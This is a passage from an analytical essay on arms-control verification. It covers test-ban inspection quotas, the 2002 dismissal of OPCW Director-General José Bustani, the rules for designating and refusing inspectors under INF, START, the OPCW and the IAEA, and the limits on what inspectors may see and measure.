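On 30 August 1961 the United States offered a different safeguard, under which any seven members of the commission could dismiss the Administrator. The two sides had by then agreed on a commission of eleven states: four from the West, four from the Soviet bloc and three neutrals. Either bloc could therefore remove an Administrator if it persuaded all three neutrals. The negotiators never discussed the offer, because that evening the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing.

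Others tried to meet Khrushchev's objection by choosing individuals whom both sides respected. In 1962 The Harvard Crimson urged Kennedy to propose a list of scientists, such as the physicist Hans Bethe, whom Soviet colleagues knew personally. An inspector's own side may worry about him because the other side trusts him. The newspaper expected critics to say that people so committed to peace might overlook violations.

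### Inspection quotas and the fear of espionage

Moscow had originally wanted a veto over every on-site inspection. It later offered to give this up in return for an annual quota. Within the quota, inspections could go ahead without Soviet consent, but the number of foreign visits would have a fixed limit. From then on much of the argument was about the size of the quota. The main figures for annual inspections on Soviet territory were:

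| Date | Western demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---:|---:|
| April 1961 | 19 to 21, according to Khrushchev | Up to 3 |
| October 1962 | At least 12 | None |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |

Khrushchev told Lippmann that the Western figure amounted to a demand for "complete reconnaissance of the Soviet Union". In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer and proposed that each country rely on its own detection systems. Khrushchev offered inspections again in a December 1962 letter to Kennedy, on the condition that Soviet crews fly the inspectors in Soviet aircraft with screened windows and that the inspectors carry no cameras. Kennedy accepted reasonable precautions and personally pledged not to use the visits to gather other information.

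The Soviet fear of espionage had some basis. In 1958 the Central Intelligence Agency had listed among the benefits of a test ban that inspection would "open up" the Soviet Union. But Western officials thought the fear was exaggerated, since a few visits to the sites of tremors would reveal little about so large a country.

Part of the disagreement over the number of inspections came from a misunderstanding. Khrushchev said he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to offer three because he believed the Americans would accept that number. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had mentioned only eight to ten. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told a Soviet scientist that a small Soviet offer would get the talks moving again. William Foster, who headed the American disarmament agency, argued that three were too few because a country would need to keep one or two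 in reserve until the end of the year to deter late cheating, which would leave as few as one for the preceding months.

As the West reduced the number of inspections it asked for, it sought more control over each one. Under its proposals of early 1963, when one nuclear side was inspected, the other would choose which tremor to investigate, lead the team and supply more than half of its technical staff. International staff would fill the remaining places. The team would have six weeks to search an area of up to 500 square kilometres, and the host could send as many observers as there were inspectors.

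Secretary of State Dean Rusk defended the change before senators in March, in a hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963). He said the new plan would put inspections "more completely in the hands of the United States and United Kingdom". He also argued that it would be simpler and cheaper, and that Washington could weigh more kinds of evidence than under an international system.

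The two sides had almost swapped positions. Washington at first favored a large international secretariat but came to prefer its own inspectors. Moscow had proposed mutual checking in 1958, but when the West offered a stronger form of it in 1963, Soviet delegates refused to discuss the details until the West accepted their inspection quota. Through most of these changes, Moscow tried to keep the number of foreigners small and to prevent anyone from overruling it. A preference for rival inspectors over international staff does not explain this record.

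In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could monitor such tests with national technical means, so the treaty created no inspectorate. Underground tests, which would have required inspectors to monitor, remained legal.

### The removal of José Bustani

The Chemical Weapons Convention created the kind of single, independent director that Khrushchev had rejected. The first Director-General of the OPCW, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, took office in May 1997 for four years. In May 2000, a year early, the members renewed his term by acclamation until May 2005. In January 2002 the United States began seeking his removal.

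Washington accused Bustani of financial mismanagement and said that the OPCW could carry out only 55 per cent of its planned inspections that year. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that Washington also faulted his judgement, alleging that he had threatened punitive inspections in five countries that had complained to him and had offered OPCW inspectors for work in Iraq against members' wishes. An American official said the last straw was Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy.

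Bustani blamed the missed inspections on budgets that Washington had kept too low. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), he said his real offence was insisting on the same access for inspectors in every country. He defended his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention as part of his duty to seek universal membership. He had offered to face an independent inquiry, but said his critics refused. Without one, it is hard to judge how far the charges of mismanagement were justified.

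The United States first asked the Executive Council, which then had 41 members, to call for the Director-General's resignation. The motion failed because it needed 28 votes, two-thirds of all members, and received 17, with 5 against and 18 abstentions. Washington then called a special session of all the treaty's parties. The American *Draft Decision Under Item Three of the Provisional Agenda* (OPCW, 2002), which 24 other governments co-sponsored, gave only one ground for dismissal, a "lack of confidence" in him.

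The full membership dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) lists Russia, China, Brazil, Belarus, Cuba, Iran and Mexico as the seven against. Britain, Germany, Japan and India voted with the United States, and France abstained. The session's rules required two-thirds of those present and voting, not counting abstentions. The 48 votes were 87 per cent of the votes cast but only a third of the organisation's 145 members. Under the Executive Council's rule of two-thirds of all members, the motion would have needed 97 votes.

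The convention did not say whether members could dismiss a Director-General. In an opinion attached to the *Note by the Director-General* (2002), the OPCW's legal adviser had concluded that they could not. The adviser cited the Director-General's fixed term and the clauses that forbid governments to instruct him or try to influence him.

Bustani took the case to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's jurisdiction, and that members had renewed his contract in 2000 only because they had no other candidate. The tribunal ruled in *Judgment No. 2232* that a Director-General is an international civil servant and can bring a case like other staff, and it set the dismissal aside in 2003. The legal commentary *Casenote* describes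 the ruling as a possible new departure in law because it overturned a decision of the organisation's whole membership.

The ruling came too late to protect Bustani's independence in office. Members had appointed his successor, Rogelio Pfirter, in July 2002, and Bustani had asked the tribunal for compensation, not reinstatement. Russia and China had voted against the dismissal, and for them the episode gave some support to Khrushchev's fear that an international director would depend on Western approval. It also somewhat reassured the United States about secretariats, because Washington had managed to replace a director it distrusted.

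### Rules that protect a director

A fixed term protects a director only if the treaty also limits dismissal. The OPCW had no rule on dismissal, so Bustani's opponents could use the ordinary voting rule. A treaty could require stated grounds, a hearing and a majority of all members, such as the seven votes out of eleven in the American proposal of 1961. These requirements would delay the removal of an incompetent director, and inspections may suffer in the meantime.

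Term limits reduce a director's need to please the governments that control reappointment. The OPCW allows two four-year terms, so Bustani could not seek a third and had less reason to give way to Washington. But term limits also force out good directors once they have learned the job. Frequent changes also create vacancies, especially if each great power can veto a successor. To avoid a gap, American negotiators proposed in 1960 that the terms of the Administrator and the deputy end in different years.

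Geographic balance makes it harder for one bloc to control the staff, but it narrows the choice of recruits. The Western test-ban plan needed more than 5,000 technicians for the control posts, about a third of them with the equivalent of a university degree. Under the thirds formula, about 1,700 would have had to come from the Soviet Union. If one group could not supply enough seismologists, the organisation would have to leave posts empty or accept less skilled people. Balance is easier among senior officials because it takes only a few qualified candidates from each side.

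Collective leadership gives each side the strongest protection but is the slowest way to make decisions. If three directors must agree before a sampling aircraft can fly, wind may disperse the radioactive debris before they do. The five deputies that negotiators agreed on in 1960 were a safeguard that would have caused less delay. They would have let each side watch the Administrator's work from inside the office and object early, without giving either side a veto over every flight.

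Negotiators can also leave the director fewer decisions to make. If a treaty sets fixed criteria for inspections or gives countries a quota of them, an inspection can begin without anyone at headquarters judging whether a government deserves suspicion. Both methods are quick, but criteria may send teams to many harmless earthquakes, and a country that has used up its quota cannot investigate the next suspicious earthquake.

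None of these rules protects the budget. The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's costs in 2002, and an OPCW official told Brugger that Washington had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. About €6 million was still unpaid that April. In the test-ban talks, the West had agreed to give each of the three nuclear powers a veto over the total annual budget, so any of them could have blocked the inspectorate's funding without dismissing anyone. A reserve fund or payment in advance would weaken this threat, though members would have to commit money before they knew how well the director would perform.

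## Naming inspectors and rejecting them by nationality or record

A host government has some say over which inspectors it admits, no matter who runs the inspectorate. Through a procedure called designation, it accepts or rejects each named person proposed as an inspector. A broad right to refuse helps the host keep out spies, but it also lets the host keep out the people most likely to find a violation.

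### Rival inspectors under INF and START

The INF Treaty required all inspectors to be citizens of the inspecting state. Within a day of the treaty's entry into force, each side had to hand over separate lists of its aircrew, its inspectors for short visits, and its resident inspectors, who would live beside a missile plant. Each list could have up to 200 names. The other side had 20 days to reply and 30 days to issue visas, in time for the first inspections.

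The inspecting side needed many of those names because, during the first round, it could run ten inspections at once with ten people on each, so 100 of its 200 visiting inspectors might be abroad at the same time. A host that could reject inspectors at will could have struck off half the list and left its rival with no reserves.

The treaty gave hosts that freedom only over residents. A host that found a proposed resident unacceptable said so within 20 days, and the name came off the list. For visiting inspectors, the rules required the host to notify the other side of "its agreement" to each person and provided no procedure for a general refusal.

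A host could still have an inspector of either type removed, even during a visit, but only if it determined that the person had broken the inspection rules, committed a crime on its territory, or previously been sentenced for a crime or expelled. Crimes and expulsions in the allied countries where the missiles were based also counted. For example, if Britain had once expelled a Soviet officer, Washington could keep that officer out of American bases.

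START narrowed the grounds for refusal. Its *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* allowed 400 visiting inspectors and 300 resident ones, whom it called monitors, and again required them to be citizens of the inspecting side. A host could object to a visiting inspector only if the person was under indictment on its territory, had a criminal conviction, or had previously been expelled by the host. Under INF, the host's own finding that an inspector had committed a crime had been enough. START let a host object to monitors and aircrew simply because it found them unacceptable.

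The host could still demand an inspector's recall if it determined that the person had broken the inspection rules, and the expulsion clause specified no grounds for expulsion. A government acting in bad faith could have used either provision to remove a capable inspector, though the other side could have retaliated in kind.

START also gave inspectors the same immunity from arrest and prosecution as diplomats. A government may send home any diplomat, even an ambassador, without explanation, but START did not let it do the same to a visiting inspector.

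The lists gave each person's name, date and place of birth and, where available, passport number. They did not have to include military rank or career. The host could check the names against its own files, and Moscow probably had files on the former military attachés among the American inspectors. But under START, Moscow could reject them only if they had a criminal record or had been expelled before.

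The host had time to make these checks because each side could change its lists only once every 21 days and add no more than 30 inspectors and 25 monitors each time. Replacing all 400 inspectors would have taken 14 rounds, or about nine months.

Neither treaty gives a reason for hosts' greater power to refuse resident inspectors. The most likely reason is that residents stayed longer. An INF team normally had 24 hours to inspect a site, with a possible extension of eight. Residents lived beside the plant and could take leisure trips up to 50 kilometres away with their escorts' permission, so they had far more time to cultivate local contacts. Refusing a resident also did less damage to verification, because the INF Treaty allowed only 30 at a plant at once and the inspecting side had up to 200 to choose from.

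New START had no resident monitors, so its inspectors had to travel in for each visit. The 2022 dispute over Russian inspectors' visas and flights showed that visits can stop without either side rejecting anyone by name. To prevent such disputes, the earlier START treaty had required hosts to issue visas within 30 days and make them valid for at least two years, but inspectors also need an open air route.

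### OPCW inspectors

OPCW members have much wider rights of refusal. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the organisation's secretariat sends each member the names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and professional experience of its proposed inspectors. A member has 30 days to reject any of them in writing. It does not have to give a reason, and silence counts as acceptance. A rejected inspector cannot work on that member's territory but can still inspect other countries.

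A member may also withdraw its acceptance of an inspector later, but the withdrawal takes effect only after 30 days. Once the member has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone named on the team. This matters especially in a challenge inspection, because the accused state may learn the location only 12 hours before the inspectors arrive, which leaves no time to remove an expert it fears.

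A START host could demand an inspector's immediate recall by alleging a breach of the rules. An OPCW host can't do this during a visit, but before a visit OPCW inspectors are much less secure than START inspectors were, because a government that expects an accusation next year can start rejecting chemists now.

The convention limits such refusals by requiring each member to accept enough inspectors for the OPCW to rotate its teams. If refusals leave too few, or otherwise hamper the secretariat's work, the Director-General must refer the matter to the Executive Council. The annex contains no provision for the Council to force a member to admit anyone.

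When one member has a facility on another's territory, either state can reject an inspector whom the other would admit. For example, the American and German governments would both have to accept anyone sent to inspect an American military depot in Germany.

Nationality rules for international inspectors are almost the opposite of those for rival inspectors. INF and START required inspectors to be nationals of the inspecting state, while the OPCW recruits from its whole membership. For challenge inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the Director-General to draw up a special list of inspectors from as wide a geographical range as possible, and it bars nationals of the accusing and accused states from the team.

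The rule covers only those two nationalities. If the United States accused Russia, a British or Belarusian inspector could still serve, although Britain is an American ally and Belarus a Russian one. Only the state that receives an inspector has a right to object, so Russia could have rejected the British inspector in advance, but the United States could not reject the Belarusian.

The accuser can, however, propose an observer, possibly one of its own nationals, to accompany the team. The accused state may refuse the observer, but the inspectors must then record the refusal in their final report. A challenge inspection can therefore combine the two models, with international staff inspecting while a representative of the rival watches.

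### IAEA inspectors

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, the template for its agreements under the NPT, also requires the host's consent to each inspector. The Director General proposes a person in writing, giving their nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to answer. The state can object then or later without giving a reason, and the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General refers the matter to the Board of Governors. The American voluntary offer agreement follows the same procedure.

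The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA wider access, makes naming inspectors a little easier for the agency. If a state does not object within three months of being told about a new inspector, it counts as having accepted that person.

The model agreement gives the IAEA weaker protection than the OPCW has. It does not prevent a state from removing an inspector after receiving notice of a visit. The IAEA's Board also becomes involved only after repeated refusals that would impede inspections, while a single damaging refusal could bring a case before the OPCW's Council.

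The main rules are:

| Inspector | Required nationality | Grounds for refusing a proposed inspector | Grounds for later removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF, visiting | Inspecting state | No general right to refuse | Breach of inspection rules, crime, past sentence or expulsion |
| INF, resident | Inspecting state | Unacceptable to the host | Same as for visiting inspectors |
| START, visiting | Inspecting state | Indictment, conviction or expulsion | The same, or breach of inspection rules |
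| START, resident | Inspecting state | Unacceptable to the host | Same as for visiting inspectors |
| OPCW | Any member, except accuser and accused in a challenge inspection | Any, with no reason required | Any, after 30 days, but not once the host has notice of an inspection |
| IAEA | No fixed nationality | Any, with no reason required | Any |

### Why rivals had more protection

Treaty law made a rival's inspectors harder to reject than international civil servants are. Both governments already assumed that the other's inspectors might spy, so if suspicion had been a valid ground for refusal, each could have rejected the other's whole list. They relied instead on escorts and on limits to what the inspectors could see.

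Each government would also be both host and inspector. If Washington had demanded the right to reject any Soviet officer, Moscow would have gained the same right over Americans and could have used it to keep out those who knew most about Soviet missiles. Because each side wanted its own inspections to work, both had reason to accept strict limits on refusals.

An international secretariat can replace a rejected inspector more easily than a rival state can. If a country rejects one OPCW chemist, the organisation can usually send another of a different nationality. International inspectors also vary more in the danger they pose. A host may trust most of the staff but worry about citizens of one hostile country, and a right to refuse individuals allows it to admit the rest. The Chemical Weapons Convention had more than 160 signatories by 1997, and negotiators would have struggled to list grounds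 for refusal that covered all the signatories' quarrels.

The tight limits on refusal suggest that Washington and Moscow each expected the other to misuse any wider power, not that they trusted each other's officers more. Which rules suit a great power better depends on whether it worries more about hosting inspections or carrying them out. The OPCW's rules give a host more control over individual visitors, while under START an inspecting power could count on getting its chosen experts onto the other side's bases.

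### The Senate vote on Condition 31

In 1997, while debating whether to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, the US Senate considered turning this right to refuse individuals into a ban on whole nationalities. The resolution before it contained 33 conditions, five of them still in dispute. One of the five, Condition 31, would have required the United States to reject every OPCW inspector from a country that supported terrorism or had violated American nonproliferation law.

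Senator Rod Grams of Minnesota argued for the ban in the Congressional Record (1997). He acknowledged that the convention already let the United States refuse specific inspectors, but he wanted a fixed policy against those from "terrorist states like Iran". He thought such inspectors would be intent on obtaining classified information or business secrets.

Opponents of the ban feared retaliation. One supporter of the convention told the Senate on 23 April, according to the Congressional Record, that other countries would most likely respond by "blackballing all American inspectors in advance". This would defeat a main purpose of joining, which was to have Americans lead in finding violations, as they had in the United Nations inspections of Iraq. The next day, the Record shows, Senator Jeff Bingaman of NewMexico pointed out that Washington could already turn away any inspector it did not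 want. He argued that writing a ban into law would give the affected countries the same ability to reject Americans.

Those countries would have had that ability anyway, since the convention gives every member the same right to refuse inspectors. The ban could only have made them more willing to use it. That fear was reasonable, though neither speaker cited a case of one country retaliating for another's refusals.

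The speaker on 23 April also objected that the ban would have excluded an honest Iranian chemist but not a known spy from a country that was not on the list. The speaker compared the existing right to reject inspectors with a defence lawyer's power to dismiss a potential juror without giving a reason. Some senators had drafted an alternative that would have made the President tell the intelligence committees the nationality of every inspector Washington accepted, along with any damaging information American agencies held about them. The committees could then have objected to particular people. Critics of the convention would not consider this, and the Senate's rules for the debate allowed only motions to strike a condition, according to the Congressional Record.

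Parts of the case against the ban could have given other members of the convention a reason to refuse American inspectors. The same speaker quoted Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a member of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, who expected inspections to yield information that Washington could compare with its own intelligence. OPCW inspectors may not take instructions from their governments, yet senators were describing American inspectors as a national advantage.

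On 24 April the Senate voted 56 to 44 for Senator Joseph Biden's amendment to remove Condition 31, according to the U.S. Senate. It was the closest of the five votes on the disputed conditions:

| Condition | Subject | For removal | Against |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 29 | Russian elimination of chemical weapons | 66 | 34 |
| 30 | Chemical weapons in other states | 71 | 29 |
| 31 | Barring certain inspectors | 56 | 44 |
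| 32 | Spread of chemical weapons technology | 66 | 34 |
| 33 | Effective verification | 66 | 34 |

The Senate then approved the convention by 74 votes to 26. Since only 26 senators opposed it, at least 18 of the 44 who had voted to keep Condition 31 must have voted for the convention, so support for the ban went well beyond senators who wanted to defeat the treaty. Senators could support both because Condition 31 would have let the United States join. The other four conditions would have kept the country out until the President could certify things that might never happen, such as ratification by North Korea.

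### American law on refusing inspectors

Congress wrote a more flexible rule into the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The provision, 22 U.S.C. 6723, lets the President decide whether to accept each OPCW inspector, and no court can review the decision. The President must give great weight to a reasonable belief that the inspector has belonged to a group involved in terrorism, has done something that would be a felony under American law, or would endanger national security or the country's economic well-being.

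This rule is based on the person's record and likely risk, not on nationality alone. But it gives the President more freedom to reject inspectors than START gave a host. Under START, the United States could keep out a Russian missile officer only if the officer had been indicted, convicted or expelled, whereas it can reject an OPCW chemist because the President believes the chemist's presence would harm the economy.

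Congress did adopt a ban by nationality for IAEA inspectors. The U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits* (2006) denies entry for inspections to nationals of any country that the Secretary of State has designated as a sponsor of terrorism. When the law passed in December 2006, those countries were Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. The ban covers inspections under the Additional Protocol and related safeguards agreements. It applies whatever the inspector's record, so an Iranian cannot inspect an American reactor for the IAEA, though one could in principle inspect an American chemical plant for the OPCW.

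The ban is narrower than Condition 31, which also covered countries that had broken American nonproliferation law. It does not breach the voluntary offer agreement, since the United States may refuse any IAEA inspector. It mainly stops a President from making an exception. The U.S. Code has no explicit rule for an inspector who is a citizen of both a listed country and another one.

Congress may have treated the two organisations differently for reasons other than greater trust in the OPCW. The IAEA had few inspections to staff in the United States, so excluding a handful of nationalities would cause little trouble. The United States also had less to fear from retaliation by the listed countries, some of which were unlikely to welcome Americans anyway.

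Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to accept between 130 and 150 IAEA inspectors and to "generally allow" those from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. It had had none with the United States since 1980, so the deal gave American inspectors no assurance of access. Washington accepted this even though it considered inspections in Iran vital, and relied on inspectors of other nationalities.

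### Iran's refusals in 2023

A state can seriously damage inspections by using its right to refuse inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors who had inspected its uranium enrichment plants. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said that this effectively removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. Iran blamed the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which had criticised it at the Board of Governors.

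Grossi condemned Iran's decision but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. The IAEA still had many other inspectors whom Iran accepted, but it had lost people who knew the plants. A newcomer may overlook an altered pipe or a change in how the operators run their centrifuges, so the number of inspectors a state accepts is a poor measure of its cooperation.

The case also shows a weakness in the model agreement. The Board may consider repeated refusals that impede inspections, but a state can reject the best experts and argue that inspections are continuing with the rest. The OPCW's wording would make this argument harder, because it lets the Director-General object to refusals that hamper the work in any way. Even after an objection, the rejected inspectors would stay out until the government changed its mind.

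Iran is not a great power, and it was in a long dispute with the IAEA over its nuclear programme, so its behaviour does not show how Washington, Moscow or Beijing would treat an inspectorate. But a great power would have the same legal right to reject inspectors under a similar agreement, and would be better able to withstand pressure from a governing board.

### The 2022 mission to Zaporizhzhia

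The possibility of refusal may influence the choice of inspectors before anyone objects. In late August 2022 the IAEA sent a mission to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces had occupied since March. According to a list seen by The New York Times, the team consisted of Grossi, who is Argentine, and 13 other experts, mostly from neutral countries and none of them American or British.

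The agency may have left out those nationalities to avoid a dispute with Moscow, since both countries were arming Ukraine. The list alone does not prove this, since a team of 14 would leave out most nationalities anyway. The mission was also unusual because the inspectors had to cross a front line and check the plant's safety and security as well as its nuclear material. Ukraine's safeguards agreement covered the plant, but the team could not get in without Russian cooperation.

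If inspectorates avoid proposing people of unwelcome nationalities, counts of formal refusals will understate hosts' influence. A Director General who expects a country to reject American inspectors may never propose any.

### Limits on the right to refuse

A treaty could limit refusals without forcing hosts to admit every inspector. The comparison to jury selection made in the Senate debate suggests one way. American courts let lawyers reject a fixed number of jurors without giving a reason, but lawyers must justify any further challenges. The OPCW's rules set no such number. An inspection treaty could let each state reject, say, ten inspectors freely and require evidence of a crime or misconduct for any further rejections.

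Such a limit would need to account for expertise. Suppose an organisation has 100 inspectors, of whom 12 understand a particular kind of plant. A state that used its ten free refusals on those specialists would leave 90 inspectors but only two who could inspect that kind of plant. A separate limit for each speciality would prevent this.

If a host must give reasons for rejecting an inspector, it may reveal how its intelligence service learned that the person works for a foreign government. A confidential hearing before a few officials would reduce that risk, but the host would have to trust them with its intelligence. START avoided the problem by limiting rejections to grounds that a government could show from its own records, such as an indictment or an earlier expulsion. As a result, each side had to admit some people it suspected.

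## Limiting what inspectors can see and measure

A host that admits an inspector can still decide much of what the inspector sees. It can choose the route, restrict the instruments, control the camera and send an escort. The INF Treaty set out these limits in detail, down to specific hours and objects.

### A short-notice inspection under the INF Treaty

When American officers wanted to inspect a working Soviet missile base, Washington sent Moscow a notice at least 16 hours before their aircraft landed. The notice went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the offices that the two governments used for treaty messages, and Moscow had an hour to acknowledge it. It gave the arrival time, the names of the inspectors and aircrew, and the time when the team would name its site, but not the site itself.

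The inspection team had to land at the permitted airport closest to the site. In the Soviet Union the choice was between Moscow and Irkutsk, so the hosts could tell roughly which region the team would inspect. Escorts met the aircraft and examined the team's equipment in front of the inspectors. They could keep any item the inspection did not require until the team left the country.

Between 4 and 24 hours after landing, the team leader named the site and gave its coordinates. The hosts then had one hour to stop any missiles, launchers or support equipment from leaving it, and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Moscow therefore knew at least 20 hours ahead that a team would inspect something, but it started with 130 possible sites. Once it knew which one the Americans had chosen, it had only an hour to move anything out.

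At the base, an escort gave the team a diagram showing every missile, launcher and piece of support equipment that the treaty covered. After a briefing of up to an hour, the 24-hour inspection began. The team had at most ten members, and at least two had to speak the hosts' language. The inspectors could split into groups of two or more, so some could watch the exits and patrol the perimeter while others searched the buildings. No vehicle large enough to carry a treaty item could leave until the team had inspected it.

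The inspectors could measure and weigh objects but could not take photographs. If they wanted a photograph, the escort took it with the team's instant camera, and each side kept a print. An inspector and an escort signed each recorded measurement. If the team could not identify an object, it asked the escort to explain. If doubts remained, the escort photographed the object, and the team put the question, the explanation and the photograph in its report.

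The two sides had four hours after the inspection to complete the report at the site. The team leader and an escort both signed it, the hosts could add comments, and each government kept a copy. The signed report left less room to dispute what the inspectors had measured, though the governments could still disagree about what the measurements meant. The team then had 24 hours to leave the country.

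### Size limits and external viewing

The inspectors had to count the treaty missiles at a site and check whether the hosts had hidden any. Missiles are large, so inspectors could usually do both without learning how one worked. They could look inside a building, vehicle or container only if it was big enough to hold a declared type of missile, missile stage, launcher or support equipment. They could only view and measure smaller ones from outside.

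Inspectors could examine a missile only from the outside. If the host said that a canister held a missile, and the canister was too small for two, they could not open it. The host had little reason to declare a missile that wasn't there, since it would count against the host. Inspectors could weigh or look inside a canister of the same size that the host said held no missile, because the host might well be hiding one.

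As a result, the inspectors learned the number of missiles and their outer dimensions, much of which the host had already declared. They did not see the guidance system, the inside of the motor or the warhead.

Inspectors living at the Votkinsk plant could not rely on size alone to identify banned missiles, because a missile that the treaty allowed could have one stage that looked like a stage of a banned one. They were therefore allowed to weigh canisters leaving the plant and examine the contents with an imaging machine. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened and measure the stages, but the missile stayed inside.

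START used the same approach for a wider range of weapons. Its annex on covered objects, the US State Department's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles*, required the escort to satisfy the inspectors about each object but usually let the escort choose how. For example, the escort might first let the inspectors measure a container. If it was too small to hold a treaty item, its inspection ended. Otherwise the escort opened it, and took out the contents if the inspectors still could not identify them. Escorts also chose where inspectors stood to look into a building, but the whole interior had to be visible from that spot.

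Another annex, the US State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, gave an American team five 30-metre measuring tapes, ten 3-metre tapes, ten plumb bobs and two neutron detectors for most inspections. Inspectors measured each dimension at least twice, until two results agreed to within one per cent. The escort took the pictures, but inspectors could look through the camera's viewfinder first. Inspectors got closest to nuclear weapons when they counted the warheads on a missile, but they had the fewest means of recording what they saw on these visits, with no camera on the equipment list.

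### An OPCW inspection

An OPCW inspection gives the team more ways to investigate. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the secretariat owns and calibrates the instruments, and member states approve the list of permitted types. The host may check each item on arrival and refuse any that does not match its description or lacks the right papers. Otherwise it cannot stop the team from bringing approved equipment that the secretariat considers necessary.

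The host must get the team to the site within 12 hours of its arrival in the country. After a briefing of up to three hours, the inspectors have a right to "unimpeded access" and choose which items to examine. They must stay within the mandate the Director-General gave them, and the convention sets narrower rules for some kinds of site.

Inspectors can interview anyone who works at the site, with host officials present. If the officials object that a question is irrelevant and the team leader disagrees, the team submits it in writing. The team may note a refusal to answer in the part of its report on the host's cooperation. It may also read any records it considers relevant.

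Host staff normally take the samples while the inspectors watch, and the host may keep a portion of each. The inspectors can analyse the samples on the spot with their own equipment. If further analysis is needed, they send the samples to at least two OPCW-approved laboratories. Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, they give the host their preliminary findings in writing and a list of everything they are taking away.

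| | INF short-notice inspection | OPCW inspection, general rules |
|---|---|---|
| Places open to inspectors | Spaces large enough for a treaty item | The inspection site, within the mandate |
| Questions to staff | Requests for clarification through the escort | Interviews with any site staff, with host officials present |
| Site records | No general right | Any that inspectors consider relevant |
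| Samples | None | Yes, for analysis on or off the site |
| Photographs | Escort takes them, and each side keeps a copy | Host takes them, and each side keeps a copy |
| Messages home | By the host's telephone to the team's embassy | To headquarters, in code and on the team's own equipment |

The OPCW needs these wider powers because chemical plants, like biological ones, can have both civilian and military uses. Measuring a reactor vessel does not show whether it makes pesticide or nerve agent.

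The state accused in a challenge inspection may have unrelated secrets at the site, so the Chemical Weapons Convention allows managed access, which lets the host hide sensitive things while inspectors still check compliance. The host can remove papers, shroud equipment and log off computers. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, so that inspectors do not learn what else the plant makes. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden objects are unrelated to the suspected violation.

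When the U.S. Senate approved the convention in 1997, it added the condition that no sample collected in the United States could be sent to a foreign laboratory for analysis. The convention requires at least two laboratories for off-site tests, so all of them would have to be in the United States. The OPCW would still choose from laboratories it had approved, but a country that accused the United States might doubt their results. Other members could cite the American rule to keep their own samples at home.

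### American rules for IAEA inspectors

The United States gave the IAEA wider access to its civil nuclear industry through an Additional Protocol that entered into force in January 2009. The IAEA developed the model for this agreement after discovering Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991. Until then its inspectors had mostly checked the nuclear material a country declared, and Iraq had built secret installations at Tuwaitha, close to a reactor they visited. The model protocol lets inspectors visit other buildings at a declared site and some places that have no nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site.

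The American version of the Additional Protocol contains a national security exclusion. The United States can deny the IAEA access to activities with direct national security significance, and to locations or information associated with them, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. It can also admit inspectors to such a place under managed access, where it may restrict their instruments and sampling or, in exceptional cases, let only individual inspectors into part of the site.

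Hirsch (2004), in *The IAEA Additional Protocol*, explains that any state with a protocol, not just a nuclear-weapon state, can ask for managed access, for instance to protect commercial secrets. Under the model text, managed access must still allow the IAEA to establish with reasonable confidence that no undeclared nuclear material or activity is present. The national security exclusion has no such condition, and the United States can use it to keep a place out of the inspection altogether.

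In an April 2002 letter to the IAEA's Director General, the American ambassador, Kenneth Brill, explained how the United States would use these rights. He called the exclusion a "unilateral prerogative" that nobody could challenge, and promised "full and repeated use" of it. He also ruled out environmental sampling at particular locations within current or former nuclear weapons production sites. This sampling tests dust, soil or air for traces of nuclear work, and at a weapons plant those traces might reveal how the United States had made its warheads.

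The Senate made closing a site to the IAEA easier than opening one. Before adding a location to the American declaration, the President had to certify that doing so would not harm national security, and Congress then had 60 days to block the addition. To remove a location for security reasons, the President only had to report the change. But some officials wanted to keep the security exclusion narrow. Linton Brooks, who ran the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, told the senators that it was "not a national inconvenience exception".

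Under the U.S. Code, government personnel must accompany IAEA inspectors throughout inspections under the protocol. At least every five years, the President must also assess the vulnerability of every site open to these inspections and the threat from foreign intelligence. The main American security concern was that inspectors might obtain classified or commercial information, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a guide from DTIRP, the Defense Department programme that prepares sites for foreign inspections.

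Few sites faced this risk. In the mid-2000s, more than 250 American facilities were eligible for IAEA inspection, but the IAEA was inspecting only four. DTIRP describes monthly visits to the four, or about 48 a year, while Hirsch counts only 18 inspections nationwide since 1980. Hirsch's figure may count facilities or rounds of inspection rather than visits.

OPCW teams receive similar attention. An FBI agent accompanies most of them in the United States, under the 1998 law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect there.

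### Suspicion of inspectors and protection of sites

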